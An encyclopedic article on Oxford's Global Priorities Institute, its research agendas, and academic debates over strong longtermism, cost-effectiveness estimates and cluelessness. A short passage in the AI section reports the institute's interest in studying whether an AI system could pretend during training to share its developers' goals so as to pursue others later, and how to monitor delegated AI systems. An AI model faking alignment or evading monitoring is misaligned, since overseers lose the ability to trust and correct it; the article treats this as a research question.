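# The Global Priorities Institute research agenda and academic longtermism

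## What did the research agenda ask, and how did it change?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford from 2018 to July 2025. Its staff studied how people with limited resources can do the most good. It began with philosophers and economists and later added a small team of psychologists. Between December 2017 and November 2024, the institute published several versions of a research agenda for academics. The 2019 and 2020 versions put longtermism first. This is the view that differences in value among today's actions and policies depend mainly on their effects on the very long-term future.

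GPI developed alongside effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and then try to do it. They have mostly backed global health, farm animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Philanthropists paid for the institute from the start. The University of Oxford thanked Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that supported effective altruism as one of its causes, in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). Open Philanthropy's first grant, of about $3.1 million, was to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff and a larger office, according to its *Global Priorities Institute*. Five more grants followed, the last for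 $3.1 million in October 2023, for a total of about $17.6 million across all six.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves was the founding director. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over in 2023. In December 2024, she announced that she was resigning for personal reasons, and Adam Bales was to serve as acting director.

### The longtermism paradigm

*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) starts from the premise that nobody can solve all the world's problems, so anyone who wants to improve the world as much as possible has to choose which problems to work on, and then how. Few actors make that choice by asking which option would do the most impartial good. Politics and weak motivation explain some of this, but Greaves and colleagues think a large part of the reason is that people don't know what a scientific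 answer would look like, and so fall back on other criteria.

The Global Priorities Institute research agenda was written to develop a missing field, global priorities research, meaning research on what to do with limited resources if the aim is to do the most good. Effective altruists had money and plenty of new ideas, but many of the ideas had little standing in universities because they lacked rigorous foundational work. The agenda was meant to get that work done, and was aimed at academics, especially economists and philosophers, who might join the institute or collaborate with it from elsewhere. It was based on a bet that governments and donors would not widely adopt an effectiveness-based approach until a broad base of good academic research existed.

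GPI proposed to work within the longtermism paradigm, in which all the consequences of an action count, including indirect ones, and count equally wherever and whenever they occur. For example, an ordinary evaluation of a programme that gives deworming drugs to schoolchildren covers the children's health and attendance. Under the paradigm, the evaluation must also include how distributing the drugs affects local politics, how the children fare as adults, what happens to untreated children, and any effect on population size or economic growth, however many generations later it occurs.

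Longtermism also requires that sentient life could last for an extremely long time and that what people do now makes some foreseeable difference to how it goes. Someone could accept both components of the paradigm and still reject longtermism, for example because they expect the effects of today's actions to fade out within a century or two. Greaves and colleagues wrote only that far-future effects "could well be" the main source of the differences in value among our best options. They also noted that mainstream economists generally think the far future is too intractable to tackle directly and recommend promoting growth instead.

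The phrase "differences in value" corrects an earlier definition. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill 2017) defined long-termism, then hyphenated, as a view about what determines the value of our actions. But a choice between actions depends only on how their values differ. If a million years of flourishing will follow whichever of two charities a donor supports, the far future makes up nearly all the value of what follows each gift but gives the donor no reason to prefer either. From 2019, the definition was about differences in value.

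The 2019 agenda has two main parts. The first covers longtermism: how to state the case for it rigorously, whether humanity's future will contain more good than bad, and whether longtermists should concentrate on preventing extinction or on trajectory changes, which are lasting improvements in how well the future goes if humanity survives. The second covers problems that any careful donor faces, longtermist or not. In one of these, which Greaves and MacAskill had already sketched in 2017, two donors agree on the best use of money but disagree about the second best. Each would like the other to pay for the first choice in full, which would free their own money for their own second choice.

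A typical question for philosophers in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) was how best to resolve the tension between the principle that all consequences count and a common view in medical ethics. On that view, a health service should consider only how much each patient needs the treatment, and it would be wrong to favour one patient because curing her also benefits other people. Greaves and colleagues asked economists what long-term effects come from the programmes that look best in the short term, such as the most effective global health projects, and whether these effects could ever exceed the expected effects of work that aims at the long term directly. If they could, a committed longtermist might have reason to fund the same health projects as everyone else.

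### How the versions differ

The 2017 version is much more openly a product of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Greaves and MacAskill complained that most academics had never heard of EA, that many of those who had were hostile, and that the small literature on it was mostly "external critique", much of it poor. They hoped the movement would do for the pursuit of good what the Enlightenment did for the pursuit of truth. They wrote that the institute's mission included gaining "widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia".

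That aim soon disappeared. By the time the institute opened, Greaves was describing its mission, in the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, as conducting and promoting foundational research, and no longer mentioned the core tenets. The 2019 agenda kept the newer wording. The documents do not show whether the founders had changed their minds about the goal or only about how to describe it to colleagues.

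The agenda's subject narrowed as its mission became more neutral. In 2017 long-termism was one of five topics under cause prioritisation, alongside animal welfare and how to compare very different causes. A separate part of the agenda covered whether anyone has a duty to practise effective altruism. In 2019 longtermism became the main focus of GPI's own research for at least the following two years. Greaves and colleagues gave three reasons: the ideas seemed plausible, they would have fairly radical implications if correct, and few people were working on them. Animal welfare moved to an appendix of subjects the institute lacked the capacity to pursue.

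The October 2020 revision, version 2.1, kept this two-part plan and added detail. It names nine research contributors, whereas the 2019 version had four authors. It groups questions under the headings of philosophy, economics and interdisciplinary work, while the 2019 version only tagged each question with its field. Greaves and colleagues also made explicit the paradigm's assumption that evaluations should use a zero rate of pure time preference, so that welfare never loses weight merely because it comes later.

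The 2020 revision added the most for economists. Forecasting, which had been in an appendix on background literature in 2019, became a section of the longtermist part. A section on economic indices grew into one on economic growth, population growth and inequality. Its questions include whether long-run growth requires a growing population, and how much longtermists should care about inequality, given that growth can shrink gaps in welfare even while gaps in wealth persist. The revision also added a question for philosophers about population axiology, the theory of how good outcomes are when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. Longtermists need such a theory because any action that changes the far future also changes who will live and how many. The new question is whether longtermism depends on one controversial axiology, such as the total utilitarian view that the best outcome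 has the greatest sum of welfare, or whether many axiologies support it.

Four years later, in November 2024, the institute replaced the single agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. In the philosophy agenda, the Global Priorities Institute (2024) dropped the title "the longtermism paradigm", explaining in a footnote that it was "somewhat confusing" because longtermism is also the name of a specific view. The complaint is fair, because under the old title even a philosopher who argued that we cannot predict the far future was working within the longtermism paradigm. The new first part is called "The Long-Term Future", and longtermism appears near its end as one view to examine.

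The philosophy team added that it did not see itself as "collectively advocating a particular view", and that its members disagreed about basic moral and empirical premises. This is close to a reversal of the 2017 mission. The economics team moved further from the old arrangement. Its agenda (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) began with general issues such as forecasting and the timing of donations, then covered catastrophes, artificial intelligence, population and governance as applications.

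### Artificial intelligence and digital minds

Artificial intelligence (AI) was present from the beginning, but at first as a concern of effective altruists rather than a subject of GPI's research. Greaves and MacAskill mentioned it in 2017 as a focus of the movement's work on existential risk. They also used it to illustrate what they called mission hedging. Someone who wants to donate to AI safety might do well to found an AI company, because the company would make its founder rich in just the circumstances where safety work is most valuable.

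AI had a modest place in the 2020 agenda, even though the institute's backers regarded AI as a leading threat to human survival. In the section on growth, Greaves and colleagues asked whether rapid improvements in AI would lead to much faster economic growth. The reading lists also included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

The change came under Vivalt, who wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that the institute was trying to expand into psychology and was looking into whether it could contribute usefully on AI, which might prove highly consequential in the near future. An interim document followed, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, which is undated but cites work up to 2023. In it, the institute's staff called AI "a new focus area for us". They wanted studies of how AI might cause human extinction or entrench a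 dictatorship, and of whether a system could pretend during training to share its developers' goals so that it could pursue different ones later. They also said they were just as interested in careful work that argues against these risks being serious as in work that argues for it.

The interim document also separates AI from longtermism. It describes the new work on AI as complementary to GPI's research on the long term but "not reliant on it", since a catastrophe within decades would matter on most moral views and ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify trying to prevent it. A researcher who found longtermism unconvincing could therefore still work on AI at GPI.

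By November 2024, AI was one of the four parts of the philosophy agenda. It overlapped with another part, on mind and value, which covered which mental properties give a being moral status and which beings have them, including animals and future "digital minds" (AI systems that might be conscious or have interests that count morally). These questions are closely connected to the older material, because anyone who proposes to weigh everyone's interests equally has to know who is included. The Global Priorities Institute pointed out that views about this can radically alter one's estimate of how well the future will go. If most minds in the far future are digital, whether they have moral status could matter more than almost anything else on the agenda.

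The economists treated AI as a new case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another whose interests differ from its own. The Global Priorities Institute asked whether economists could design mechanisms that lead AI systems to tell the truth, how people should monitor systems to which they gradually delegate more tasks, and how to model agents with no incentive to resist or deceive their operators. It also asked whether tasks that are hard to automate would hold back explosive growth.

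*New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) announced the three documents on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. A reader there asked why the agenda had broadened when GPI's budget seemed to be shrinking. Vivalt replied that the team itself had become broader and that the agenda was now meant chiefly for researchers at other institutions. She described the document as forward-looking but also "naturally driven by the hires we already made". AI's new place in the agenda therefore partly reflects whom GPI had recruited, and may not be a collective ranking of the world's problems.

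Vivalt conceded that funding was "not as free as it was previously" but thought the reader's account was misleading, because Open Philanthropy was not the only funder and its grants covered activities many years ahead. She said the institute had skipped that year's fellowship programme because it took up an enormous amount of researchers' time and most of the benefit came from the few best participants.

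### What the institute produced, and for whom

The agenda had some influence on what people worked on, because the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) used similar criteria to choose projects. GPI told fellowship applicants that it judged a proposed paper by whether it would advance thinking on an issue of crucial importance to doing the most good, and whether it would inspire other academics to take up such an issue. An excellent contribution to the existing literature on a topic such as discounting would not normally be a high priority on that basis alone. GPI also told applicants that it mainly aimed to inform people already committed to doing the most good, and did only a limited amount of research solely to increase their number.

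Over seven years the Global Priorities Institute held 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures (named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson) and a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. Its predoctoral programme in economics gave graduates research experience before a doctorate. The institute reports 14 alumni placements on its closing page, including at Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. Those placements may matter as much as the papers, because the institute's plan depended on interesting the next generation of economists.

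The papers usually appeared first in a working paper series, which was also open to outside scholars. In one line of work, Greaves and colleagues asked in 2020 what a long-term perspective would mean for political theory, and whether it favours utopian blueprints or open, exploratory institutions. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) then proposed a field of research on such questions in a GPI working paper, *Longtermist political philosophy*, and argued that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. Their paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

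*Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025, is the programme's largest product. It runs to 608 pages, is free to read online, and has an introduction and 30 chapters by philosophers, economists, psychologists, lawyers and others. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism more loosely than the agenda did, as roughly the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority" today. A person could accept this and still deny that far-future effects dominate the comparison of today's options, because a key priority need not outweigh all others. The stricter claim appears in Greaves and MacAskill's chapter on strong longtermism, the thesis that far-future effects decide today's most important choices. The book also includes chapters by critics. Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, and Emma Curran's chapter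 concerns the complaints that future people could bring.

Donors from the effective altruism movement paid for the institute to study the movement's central ideas, and its founders began by hoping that academia would accept those ideas. Open Philanthropy placed its first grant within its interest in supporting effective altruism, and in 2021 it filed another under growing the community of people who do research on humanity's long-run future. One might therefore worry that the institute would find, on the whole, that longtermism is true and that preventing extinction is the best use of money.

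The Global Priorities Institute's list of papers by its own staff includes work on objections to longtermism. Among them are Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, which disputes the astronomical value that longtermists attach to reducing existential risk. Thorstad also wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which attacks an idea behind much of the alarm about AI, and later co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*. The institute posted summaries of both Thorstad papers on the EA Forum. In 2017, Greaves and MacAskill had already invited work that either defended or criticised the effective altruism movement's beliefs, writing that "either type of project would be appealing to us".

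The funding and the founders' commitments probably did influence which questions GPI chose. GPI gave priority to projects that bore on how to do the most impartial good. By that standard, someone who thinks ethics should start elsewhere had less to offer. According to the 2024 philosophy agenda, questions about the limits of the impartial perspective "play some role in GPI's research, but are not the main focus". Most of the objections GPI published are the kind a sympathetic insider would raise, about numbers, predictions and decision rules, though these can still be very damaging.

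### Closure

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its closing page gives no reason. Readers sometimes confuse it with the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate and older Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. That institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the institute's closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy, a reason given only for that institute's closure.

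Much of the research had moved away from Oxford before the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed. Vivalt wrote in December 2024 that most of the economics and psychology research GPI supported already took place elsewhere. She took this as a sign that the field had matured, and added that academics tend to spread out anyway because their employers want variety. Barrett and Thorstad now work at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. GPI expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue many lines of its work, and left its three 2024 agendas online for them. It also left the 2020 agenda online for the economics topics that the newer economics agenda omits.

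## Does the far future matter most?

*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill (2021), is the best-known answer to the agenda's call for a rigorous case. They argue that strong longtermism holds on many ethical views besides the total utilitarian one they start from. The paper is an earlier version of their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*.

### The axiological thesis

The axiological form of strong longtermism is about which options are best. In their 2021 wording, Greaves and MacAskill make two claims about "the most important decision situations facing agents today":

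- "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
- Each of these near-best options also "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future".

Greaves and MacAskill take the far future to start about 100 years after a decision. They measure benefits against wasting the money, and they judge an option by what someone could reasonably expect when choosing it, however things turn out. They focus on how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and on which career a person should choose.

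They try to establish both claims by showing that some option does far more good after the first century than any option does within it. Suppose one option would do 1,000 units of far-future good without making the near future worse, while no option does more than 1 unit of near-future good. Any option within 10% of the best must then do at least 900 units of good in total. At most 1 of those units comes from the near future, so at least 899 come from the far future.

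Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* stated the thesis more broadly, applying it to "a wide class of decision situations". Their main example was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 to spend on whatever would most improve the world, and they assumed an expected future population of at least 10¹⁵ people. By 2021 they had restricted the thesis to the most important decisions, replaced Shivani with a whole society as the main example, and raised their main estimate of the future population to 10²⁴.

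### Lives saved per $100

That estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, roughly as long as a mammalian species might last, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ more people. Greaves and MacAskill expect about 10²⁷ if people fill the solar system and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds fill the Milky Way. An expected number weights each scenario by its probability, so the largest scenarios dominate the total. Even a 0.01% chance that ordinary biological people settle the whole galaxy adds 10³² lives to the expected number.

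Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they don't want the argument to depend entirely on tiny chances of enormous populations. They therefore repeat each calculation with 10¹⁸ lives, the expected number from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system, and with 10¹⁴.

Their near-term benchmark is handing out insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the near-term good that $100 can do, although they accept that a more speculative project, or one that helps farm animals, might do better.

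Greaves and MacAskill's most easily quantified example is asteroid detection. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. To estimate the effect of more detection, Greaves and MacAskill multiply three numbers: a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid over 10 kilometres wide hits Earth in the next century, a 1% chance that such a collision would cause extinction, and a 5% cut in that risk if people saw the asteroid coming. The result, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, is a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion.

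Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, so each $100 spent would reduce the risk of extinction by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If there are 10²⁴ future lives, $100 would save about 300,000 of them in expectation. If there are 10¹⁴, it would save 0.00003, far fewer than $100 spent on bednets. Finding asteroids and buying bednets would save the same number of lives per $100 if there were about 9 × 10¹⁶ future lives.

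The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the future. On the main estimate, asteroid detection beats bednets by a factor of about ten million, so the guesses of 1% and 5% could be badly wrong without changing the ranking. If the future contains 10¹⁸ lives, the factor is only about 11, and cutting both guesses to a quarter would reverse the ranking.

The risk figures are also very uncertain. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) used an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the system would cost $400 per life, ten times better than bednets. With the same population but the working paper's figures, asteroid detection is about 900 times worse than bednets.

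The table gives Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the lives saved by $100, or the equivalent in value.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey (already done) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
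| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI is the only new spending that beats bednets on all three estimates. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tended to give. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent such a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports figures like these. However, the example with the best evidence beats bednets only if the future is much larger than ordinary human life on Earth.

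These calculations also assume that the effects last. Greaves and MacAskill rely on persistent states, which tend to continue for a very long time once the world enters them. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball blown around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such state. Rule by a superintelligent AI system might be another, because the system could copy itself indefinitely and hold power for as long as civilisation lasts. If no current project were good enough, a society could still fund research to find a better one, or invest its money until an opportunity came up.

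Greaves and MacAskill think their case is weakest on the cost-effectiveness numbers, our cluelessness about long-run effects, and whether it is fanatical to pursue tiny chances of enormous benefits. Their case also fails if we discount future welfare by even a modest amount each year merely because it comes later.

### From "best" to "ought"

An option can be best without being one we are obliged to choose. Most people think rights limit what anyone may do for the greater good, and that people may sometimes put their own interests first. Deontic strong longtermism is the further claim that, in the same important decisions, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

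Greaves and MacAskill defend this with an argument from high stakes. They hold that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley illustrate the idea with a child at a shallow pond. You may keep your clothes dry if she just wants her football back, even if her joy would outweigh your annoyance, but you have to wade in if she is drowning. They argue that longtermist projects are more like saving the drowning child, because these projects do so much more good than the alternatives.

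In *Staking Our Future*, a response to the 2019 version, Mogensen accepts that the far future largely determines which options are best, but rejects the principle that high enough stakes turn the best option into a duty. He borrows a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a man called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television station, and nobody can rescue him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones however many viewers are watching. But if the viewers' enjoyment adds up, then with enough viewers the outcome is better if he keeps suffering. In Jones's case, then, no amount of extra value creates a duty to bring about the better outcome.

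Mogensen's main objection is about who will exist. In one example, Hiroko can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. If blindness lowers welfare, it would be better to wait. But if she conceives now, her child is no worse off, since that child would otherwise never have existed. Mogensen points out that it is permissible for her to have a blind child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a sighted one. He thinks anyone who says it is wrong for her to have the blind child rather than the sighted one needs to explain why.

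If Hiroko may make that choice once, she may presumably make it repeatedly, and the total loss of value then grows without limit. High stakes still don't create a duty, which Mogensen explains by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. The prospect of a happy child can justify the burdens a couple takes on, but it doesn't oblige them to have the child.

Work on the far future also changes who will live, so on this view it can be the best thing to do without being obligatory. Mogensen adds that it would mostly replace people who would already do well with others who would do even better, the case in which a duty seems least plausible. But he also considers a version of the view on which we have a duty not to create lives full of suffering, so preventing terrible futures could still be an obligation.

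Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy changes who those people will be. The example is good but doesn't settle the matter. Governments could owe some of this duty to people already alive, including today's children, but that would not explain much concern about damage after 2100.

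The 2021 argument is less vulnerable to objections about rights and personal sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill exclude cases with serious moral constraints, and donating to pandemic prevention violates nobody's rights. They also accept that there may be a limit on how much morality can demand, but think rich societies are far from reaching it.

### Small benefits to very many people

The Jones case also raises the more general question of when we may add up benefits to different people. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, thinks Mogensen was too quick to treat this as a side issue. On non-aggregative views, we should help whoever faces the most serious harm, however many others face lesser ones. On partially aggregative views, we may add up harms only when they are similarly serious, so ten severe disabilities could outweigh one death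 but no number of headaches could.

Heikkinen, a philosopher at University College London, imagines that Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. On both kinds of view, she should save the one person. Someone could agree that the foundation produces the better outcome and still think Lisa ought not to choose it, so the axiological thesis might be true even if the deontic one is false.

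Longtermists mostly want to prevent deaths, however, and a partially aggregative view allows us to add deaths together. Risk is the greater difficulty. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (AMF is a charity that distributes bednets) applies a view on which we have to weigh people's moral claims one by one. The strength of a claim depends largely on how much that person can expect to gain. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1.2 billion on asteroid detection reduces each living person's risk of dying in an extinction by 1 in 300 billion. The same sum spent on bednets would save about 300,000 lives, if the benefits scale up as they assume. A child in a malarial region would have a far stronger claim to bednets than anyone has to asteroid detection.

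Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views would wrongly rule out other duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could expect to do very little for any particular person, but sometimes had a clear duty to act. They admit that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which is arguably what happens when a donor funds work on asteroid risks instead of bednets.

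Mogensen gives a stronger example, in which we can either save one dying patient or vaccinate a whole population against the disease. If a guaranteed benefit to one person always takes priority over tiny chances of benefiting others, we should save the patient even when the vaccine would save millions of lives. He finds this extremely implausible.

Someone who refuses to add up small benefits could avoid this result by considering the harms people will eventually suffer instead of each person's chance of suffering them. Preventing a catastrophe can then still be a duty, because it prevents a great many deaths. But if less probable claims count for less, the duty covers only actions that substantially change somebody's risk. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against these ethical views than to accommodate them.

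### Does it matter if nobody comes after us?

On a person-affecting view, adding happy people does not in itself make the world better. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but the absence of later generations would be at worst neutral, since nobody would be there to miss out. Almost all the lives counted in the asteroid and pandemic calculations belong to people who would never exist if humanity died out, so on this view the calculations no longer favour preventing extinction over bednets. Greaves and MacAskill note that standard versions of the view do not specify how to treat risk, and that the philosopher Teruji Thomas explored several ways of extending them.

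Greaves and MacAskill answer with a different example. If a dictator used superintelligent AI to entrench his rule, a huge population might still exist for millions of years, and work on AI could make those lives better. This is an improvement under "wide" person-affecting views, which match people in one possible future with people in another and compare how well off they are. Under "narrow" views, futures with entirely different people can't be compared, so improving AI's effects would not make the far future better either. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views for this reason.

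Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate needs adjusting before a supporter of a wide view can use it. The 0.1% includes every AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and some of those might leave nobody alive. Only the catastrophes that leave a large population behind would count in the same way on a person-affecting view. Greaves and MacAskill don't say what share of the 0.1% those make up.

### A longer future or a better one?

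Greaves and MacAskill's case for preventing extinction assumes that future people will, on average, have lives well worth living. If the future contains more bad than good, preventing extinction makes things worse, but improving AI's effects could still help.

Mogensen thinks we can be almost certain that some future lives will be so full of suffering that they are not worth living, but that many more will be good. The answer may also depend on animals, however. In *Summary thread*, Tremlett (2025) collected contributors' summaries of their own chapters in *Essays on Longtermism*. In one of them, Heather Browning writes that animals already outnumber humans by orders of magnitude and that many suffer a great deal, on farms and in the wild. She and Walter Veit argue that animal welfare is likely to dominate any estimate of how good the future will be, unless we give it very little weight.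 They recommend changing human values so that later institutions go on caring about animals, which would be a trajectory change.

Simple arithmetic helps to compare survival with trajectory change. Ignoring the near term, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. If the chance is 90%, removing all the risk would raise the expected value by only about 11%. If the future would otherwise be half as good as it could be, making it as good as possible would double the expected value. These numbers are invented, and the better choice also depends on which of the two is easier to change.

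In the thread that Tremlett started, Toby Ord describes a mathematical framework for comparing such changes. He draws humanity's future as a curve showing how much value there is at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Speeding up progress by a year moves the curve one year earlier. If humanity still ends on the same date, it gains about a year at the final level of value, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity just loses a year.

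An enhancement instead multiplies the value of every later moment by some factor, so it is worth more if the future is longer or better. The same is true of reducing existential risk. Ord concludes that merely advancing progress is unlikely to be as valuable as reducing this risk, but that changing the relative progress of different areas might be.

Even someone who cares mainly about how many people will live need not concentrate on extinction. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden compare it with a catastrophe that kills 10% of the population. If the population never recovers, 10% of all future lives are lost too, so the long-term loss is proportional to the immediate one, as it is with extinction. Extinction deserves special priority only if humanity would at least partly recover from the smaller disaster. Alexandrie and Eden found no recovery in any of three population models if the disaster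 destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, because the economic conditions that influence birth rates remain the same. If those models are right, longtermists have as much reason, in proportion to the deaths, to prevent smaller catastrophes as to prevent extinction.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) ask how much the standard argument would establish if every premise were correct. They think it supports only a minimal form of longtermism, in which it is extremely important, for the sake of the far future, that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers direct much more effort to existential risks from technology. This might require less than 2% of world GDP. The far future might not matter at all in most other decisions.

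Expansive longtermism goes further in three ways. On this view, many kinds of action, not just work on a few technologies, would greatly improve the far future. Effects on the far future would be the main consideration in nearly every decision that nearly anyone makes, perhaps even what to have for breakfast. And this would remain true for decades, even if more than half of world GDP were spent on improving the far future.

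The asteroid and AI calculations give little support for any of this, because they concern a few projects at roughly the current level of spending. Greaves and MacAskill relied on how few people worked on AI safety in 2021, and said they weren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects.

Greaves and Tarsney think some options beyond direct work on technological risks are plausible. Better education might produce voters who demand more preparation for pandemics, and better forecasting might give people earlier warning of new dangers. But these options depend on longer and more speculative chains of cause and effect. If it turns out that nothing works except reducing technological risks, they argue, it would be more informative to say that those risks matter most, and the word "longtermism" could mislead donors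 into funding hopeless projects.

Many people who care about the far future don't endorse the stronger claims. Ord, for example, wrote in the 2024 discussion *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* that he does not endorse strong longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney say that expansive longtermism may be true but that the arguments for it are much weaker, and that they often lean different ways on whether those arguments succeed.

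## Can we know enough about long-run effects to act on them?

Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism assumes that some actions will foreseeably improve the far future. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) gives reasons to doubt this. The paper attacks the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. It argues that most of an act's consequences are too remote for anyone to foresee. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* calls the foreseeable ones "a drop in the ocean". If all of an act's consequences count, we hardly ever know which acts are right.

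In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who is said to have saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves shows how even a trivial act can change history. Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. You both get everywhere else slightly later, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and that delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child goes on to do is partly a result of your stopping, and much of it will matter more than helping one person across the road.

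Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that these effects are unlikely to cancel out completely. If you take a million steps, each forwards or backwards at random, you will typically finish several hundred steps from where you started. She therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

We can choose by expected value without knowing how things will turn out. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does. If the two are equally probable, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value, so we can choose based on the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

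Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, but dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version. We still think it unreasonable to be 90% sure that an unfamiliar coin will land heads, and medical statistics depends on similar assumptions. Elinor Mason had argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we can't defend the principle independently but can't reason about practical matters without it.

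Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one option's indirect effects to be much better, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is malaria nets, which affect the size of the population by saving children's lives. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume that they cancel out.

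*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness matters. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all fit her description of it, yet most people make such decisions without much distress. She suspects that either donors worry too much or her account misses the real source of their worry.

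### Imprecise credences

Suppose a programme saves 10 lives now and will later either save another 1,000 or cause 1,000 deaths. If each later outcome has a probability of 0.5, the expected value is +10 lives, so the programme is worth running. But suppose the evidence only narrows the probability of the good outcome to between 0.49 and 0.51. The expected value then ranges from −10 to +30 lives, and we can't say whether the programme does more good than harm.

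A range like this is an imprecise credence. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in a complex case should keep every probability the evidence allows, instead of picking one. This differs from a tie, because if two options were exactly equal, saving one extra life now under one of them would make it better. Here an extra life only moves the range to between −9 and +31, which still doesn't settle which option is better.

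Mogensen applies this to two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to fulfil a critically ill child's wish, such as being Batman's sidekick for a day in San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists find it easy to choose the Against Malaria Foundation.

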